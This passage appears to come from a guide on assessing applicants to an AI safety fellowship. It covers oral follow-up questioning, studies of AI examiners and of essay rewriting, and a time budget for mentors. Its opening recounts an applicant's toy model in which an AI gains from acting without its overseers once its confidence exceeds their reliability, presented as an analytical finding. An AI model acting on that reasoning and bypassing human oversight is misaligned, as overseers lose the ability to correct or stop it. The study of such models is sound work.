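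The mentor then asks what happens if the AI is 99 per cent sure of its plan. Anna works out that acting alone is now worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.4, so the AI does better if nobody can stop it. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the AI's confidence in its plan exceeds the overseers' reliability. She concludes that the claim in the last line of her passage, that deference remains stable as capabilities grow, is false in her own model.

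The passage is as empty as before, but Anna now looks like a promising applicant. She had a definite idea that the passage didn't contain, and she found the idea's main weakness within minutes. Without questioning her, a mentor could have mistakenly rejected her based on the text, or read her idea into it and been right to accept her only by luck.

The assessment of Ben can change too. If he can't say why the scores come out equal, and answers the point about Armstrong by repeating his passage, he probably doesn't understand the argument. Perhaps he got it from a model and wrote it up in rough English. The argument is still correct about the version it describes, so a forum could reasonably keep the post, but the mentor has much less reason to take Ben on.

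### Trials of follow-up questioning

Ipeirotis and Rizakos turned to oral exams because many students in their AI product management course at New York University handed in clear, well-argued project analyses but could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. Fortune (2026) reports the same complaint from college instructors across the United States. Both accounts are teachers' impressions, with no count of how many students struggled or how many had used AI.

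One trial measured how well students could explain their own work, though the work was computer programs rather than prose. In *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), an AI system questioned 247 students at Bar-Ilan University about code they had submitted for an operating systems course that allowed AI use. Each exam had three questions about specific lines and lasted up to 16 minutes, and students typed their answers. The examiner could also ask what the program would do with a different input or after a change to the code. Students got full marks for explaining what their code did and why, and three out of five for explaining only what it did. One model graded the code without seeing the exam, and another graded the transcript without direct access to the code.

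On the exercise that everyone had to take, exam scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.21 to 0.06), so good code was no guide to whether its author could explain it. The scores did correlate with students' average grades in the rest of their degree (0.42). For a mentor, this is the best available evidence that questioning reveals something that finished work doesn't.

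The study has some weaknesses. Articulate students may get better grades and type better explanations, so part of the 0.42 could reflect fluency. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the AI's scores with those of human examiners. The code grader also wrongly took points off 148 of 216 submissions for a fault in a file supplied by the course staff, which could have hidden a weak correlation. Mentors also have to judge conceptual arguments without the definite answer that a question about a line of code usually has.

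Two cases from the course show that questioning and detection can disagree. One student's code showed strong signs of AI writing, but the student explained a six-stage sequence of commands step by step and scored 92. Another couldn't explain the command that ended a loop in their own program, and said they hadn't written it. That student still scored 69, compared with medians of 80 to 88 on the three exercises, so the penalty for not understanding one's own work was fairly mild.

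A poor explanation doesn't prove that a model did the work. Sarne and colleagues cite research from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code. But AI can make this worse. They also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learning an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well if they had AI help.

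There is much less evidence from alignment. One applicant to the summer 2024 MATS cohort, who was invited to a dozen interviews, reported that most lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others mostly answered the applicant's questions. The applicant regretted studying the mentors' papers in detail instead of preparing more ideas and follow-up proposals. Seven mentors who discussed their 2022 fellows valued concrete models of AI safety, which a live discussion can reveal. Some also wished that fellows would explain their work more concisely, so fluency probably helps in these conversations too. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of interview ratings with the research that fellows later did.

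### Rewriting every application in one style

A program could try to remove the effect of style by having a model rewrite all applications in the same plain prose before anyone grades them. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) tested something similar on 20,759 essays by American school students. Students from richer families scored 0.67 points higher than those from poorer families on a six-point scale. GPT-4o, instructed to keep the content, rewrote every essay at six levels of writing quality. A statistical model trained on the human graders' scores then predicted each version's score.

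Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute 69 per cent of the gap to content, 26 per cent to style and the rest to differences in scoring. With ordinary rewrites that had no target level, the share for content was 76 per cent. So rewriting essays in a common style would apparently leave most of the gap in place, which is encouraging for a program meant to rank ideas.

But no person graded the rewrites, and the statistical model can't measure whether an argument is sound. It used a numerical summary of each essay's meaning and 355 measures of its style. The style measures could explain about 98 per cent of the variation in scores that the summary of meaning explained. Some of what the paper counts as content may therefore be style that survived the rewriting, such as how fully a student develops each point.

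Rewriting can also improve an idea. In one of the paper's examples, a student wrote that some people want teachers to design summer projects so that students can learn over the summer. The highest-level rewrite says that teachers would provide "a structured opportunity" for learning, which is a better reason than the student gave. GPT-4o checked the rewrites for changed content and rejected 1.6 per cent of the ordinary ones and 4 per cent of the highest-level ones. The true rates could be higher, since GPT-4o had also written the rewrites.

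AI editing can damage an idea just as easily. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, and found large changes in meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The edited essay gives a reason for the opposite conclusion, and a grader would blame the student. Better models may make fewer such mistakes than these small, cheap ones, but a single reversed comparison can ruin a conceptual argument.

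Applicants could prevent some of these problems by correcting the plain version of their text before anyone graded it. A program could also use rewriting only to test its graders, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend for AI reviewers. For each of 50 applications, it would prepare a plain version that the author approved, then give the original and the plain version to different graders. If their rankings differed much more than those of two graders reading the same version, the program would know that style was affecting its decisions. No fellowship appears to have published such a test.

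Plain rewriting also makes it harder to tell where ideas came from. When Zou and colleagues reduced the AI-written sentences in their reviews to short statements of the main point, their models became worse at telling human, AI and mixed ideas apart. Their F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent. Much of the original success had depended on wording, so a mentor who wants to know whose idea it was will still have to ask the writer.

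### Fast talkers, slow thinkers and rehearsed answers

Spoken fluency can mislead a mentor as much as written fluency can. The Dr. Fox lecture is one example. Ipeirotis and Rizakos made communication one of the five qualities they graded in their oral exam, and an international student in their course sometimes had difficulty "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Among students who answered a survey, 83 per cent in the first class and 63 per cent in the second found the oral exam more stressful than a written one.

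Students who talked for longer didn't tend to get higher scores in these exams. The shortest exam in the first class, at nine minutes, earned the highest score. The correlation between length and score was close to zero in that class (−0.09) and moderately negative in the second (−0.30). This is somewhat reassuring, but exam length doesn't measure fluency, and the study had no data on whether second-language speakers got lower scores than they deserved.

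Details of the format probably matter a good deal. The AI examiner at first took five seconds of silence to mean that the call had dropped and asked whether the student was still there, often while the student was thinking. It also asked several questions at once in 31 per cent of its turns, until a program that checked for this cut the figure to 11 per cent. Human interviewers have the same habits, but they can ask one question at a time, allow half a minute of silence and let the applicant type.

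Sending the questions a day ahead or holding a written exchange over several days helps slow thinkers and second-language writers most. The written exchange also resembles how conceptual researchers work. But both formats give applicants time to get the answers from an AI model. A reasonable compromise is to send the main questions ahead and save one small change for the conversation, such as a different assumption in the applicant's own example. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, similarly raises the idea of having students modify their own homework in real time.

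Applicants can also rehearse with AI. Ipeirotis and Rizakos aren't worried about this, because a student who has practised until they can answer any follow-up question has learned the material. That reasoning works for a course, but a mentor also wants to know whether the applicant can find ideas, and someone who has thoroughly rehearsed a model's argument may not be able to. The best protection is probably to spend ten minutes discussing a problem that neither the mentor nor the applicant has prepared, without expecting a finished answer.

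Live coaching is harder to stop. Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that a fluent student who repeats answers from a hidden headset would leave no trace in the video or transcript. Sarne and colleagues used a room with cameras and a locked-down computer, which isn't practical for applicants on several continents. A fellowship could let applicants openly use a language model in part of the interview, or hold a short in-person trial before making its final decisions.

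Interviewers also differ from one another. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which reviews earlier work on oral exams, finds that consistency depends on having a script, and cites evidence that stress falls after a student's first exam. That favours a short ungraded practice run. Having two readers score independently, and write down their scores before they talk, gives some protection against one person's taste. The three AI graders in New York gave identical scores in 29 per cent of cases at first and in 74 per cent after reading each other's reasons. They may have corrected mistakes or just moved towards one another, and only the first scores show how much their independent judgements differed.

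### A time budget for 100 applicants

All of this takes up mentors' time, which was the most consistent objection at the computing teachers' workshop. Here is a rough time budget for 100 applicants, with guesses for how long each step takes.

| Step | Applicants | Minutes each | People | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the page | 100 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
| Discussion where the readers disagree | 20 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
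| Written questions and replies | 30 | 25 | 1 | 13 |
| Conversation and notes | 12 | 45 | 2 | 18 |
| All steps | | | | About 70 |

Four people would need about 18 hours each. With one reader, one interviewer and no discussions, the total falls to about 38 hours. A mentor who meets four fellows for an hour each per week over twelve weeks spends 48 hours in meetings alone, so even the shorter version is a lot for one person. It is easier to justify for a group of mentors who share applicants.

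Reading takes up most of the time, and a short conversation with every applicant might use staff time better. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. This took about 180 staff hours, or almost nine minutes per exam. At the same ratio, ten-minute conversations with 100 applicants would take about 29 hours, less than the two readers need, although the interviewer would still have to look at each application first. This would suit a program that no longer trusts written answers, but it gives the most weight to quick speech.

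Running the full procedure on all 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 would take more than 1,500 hours, so some screening has to come first. An AI examiner could question all of them for about $3,000 in model costs, based on Sarne and colleagues' upper figure of $1.37 per exam. But nobody has shown that an AI examiner can judge answers about a conceptual argument, and AI graders are biased toward certain styles.

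A program can check any screening method by giving five of the 30 places for written questions to applicants picked at random from those it was about to reject. If one of them reasons as well as Anna did about her 99 per cent case, the screening is missing people the program wants.
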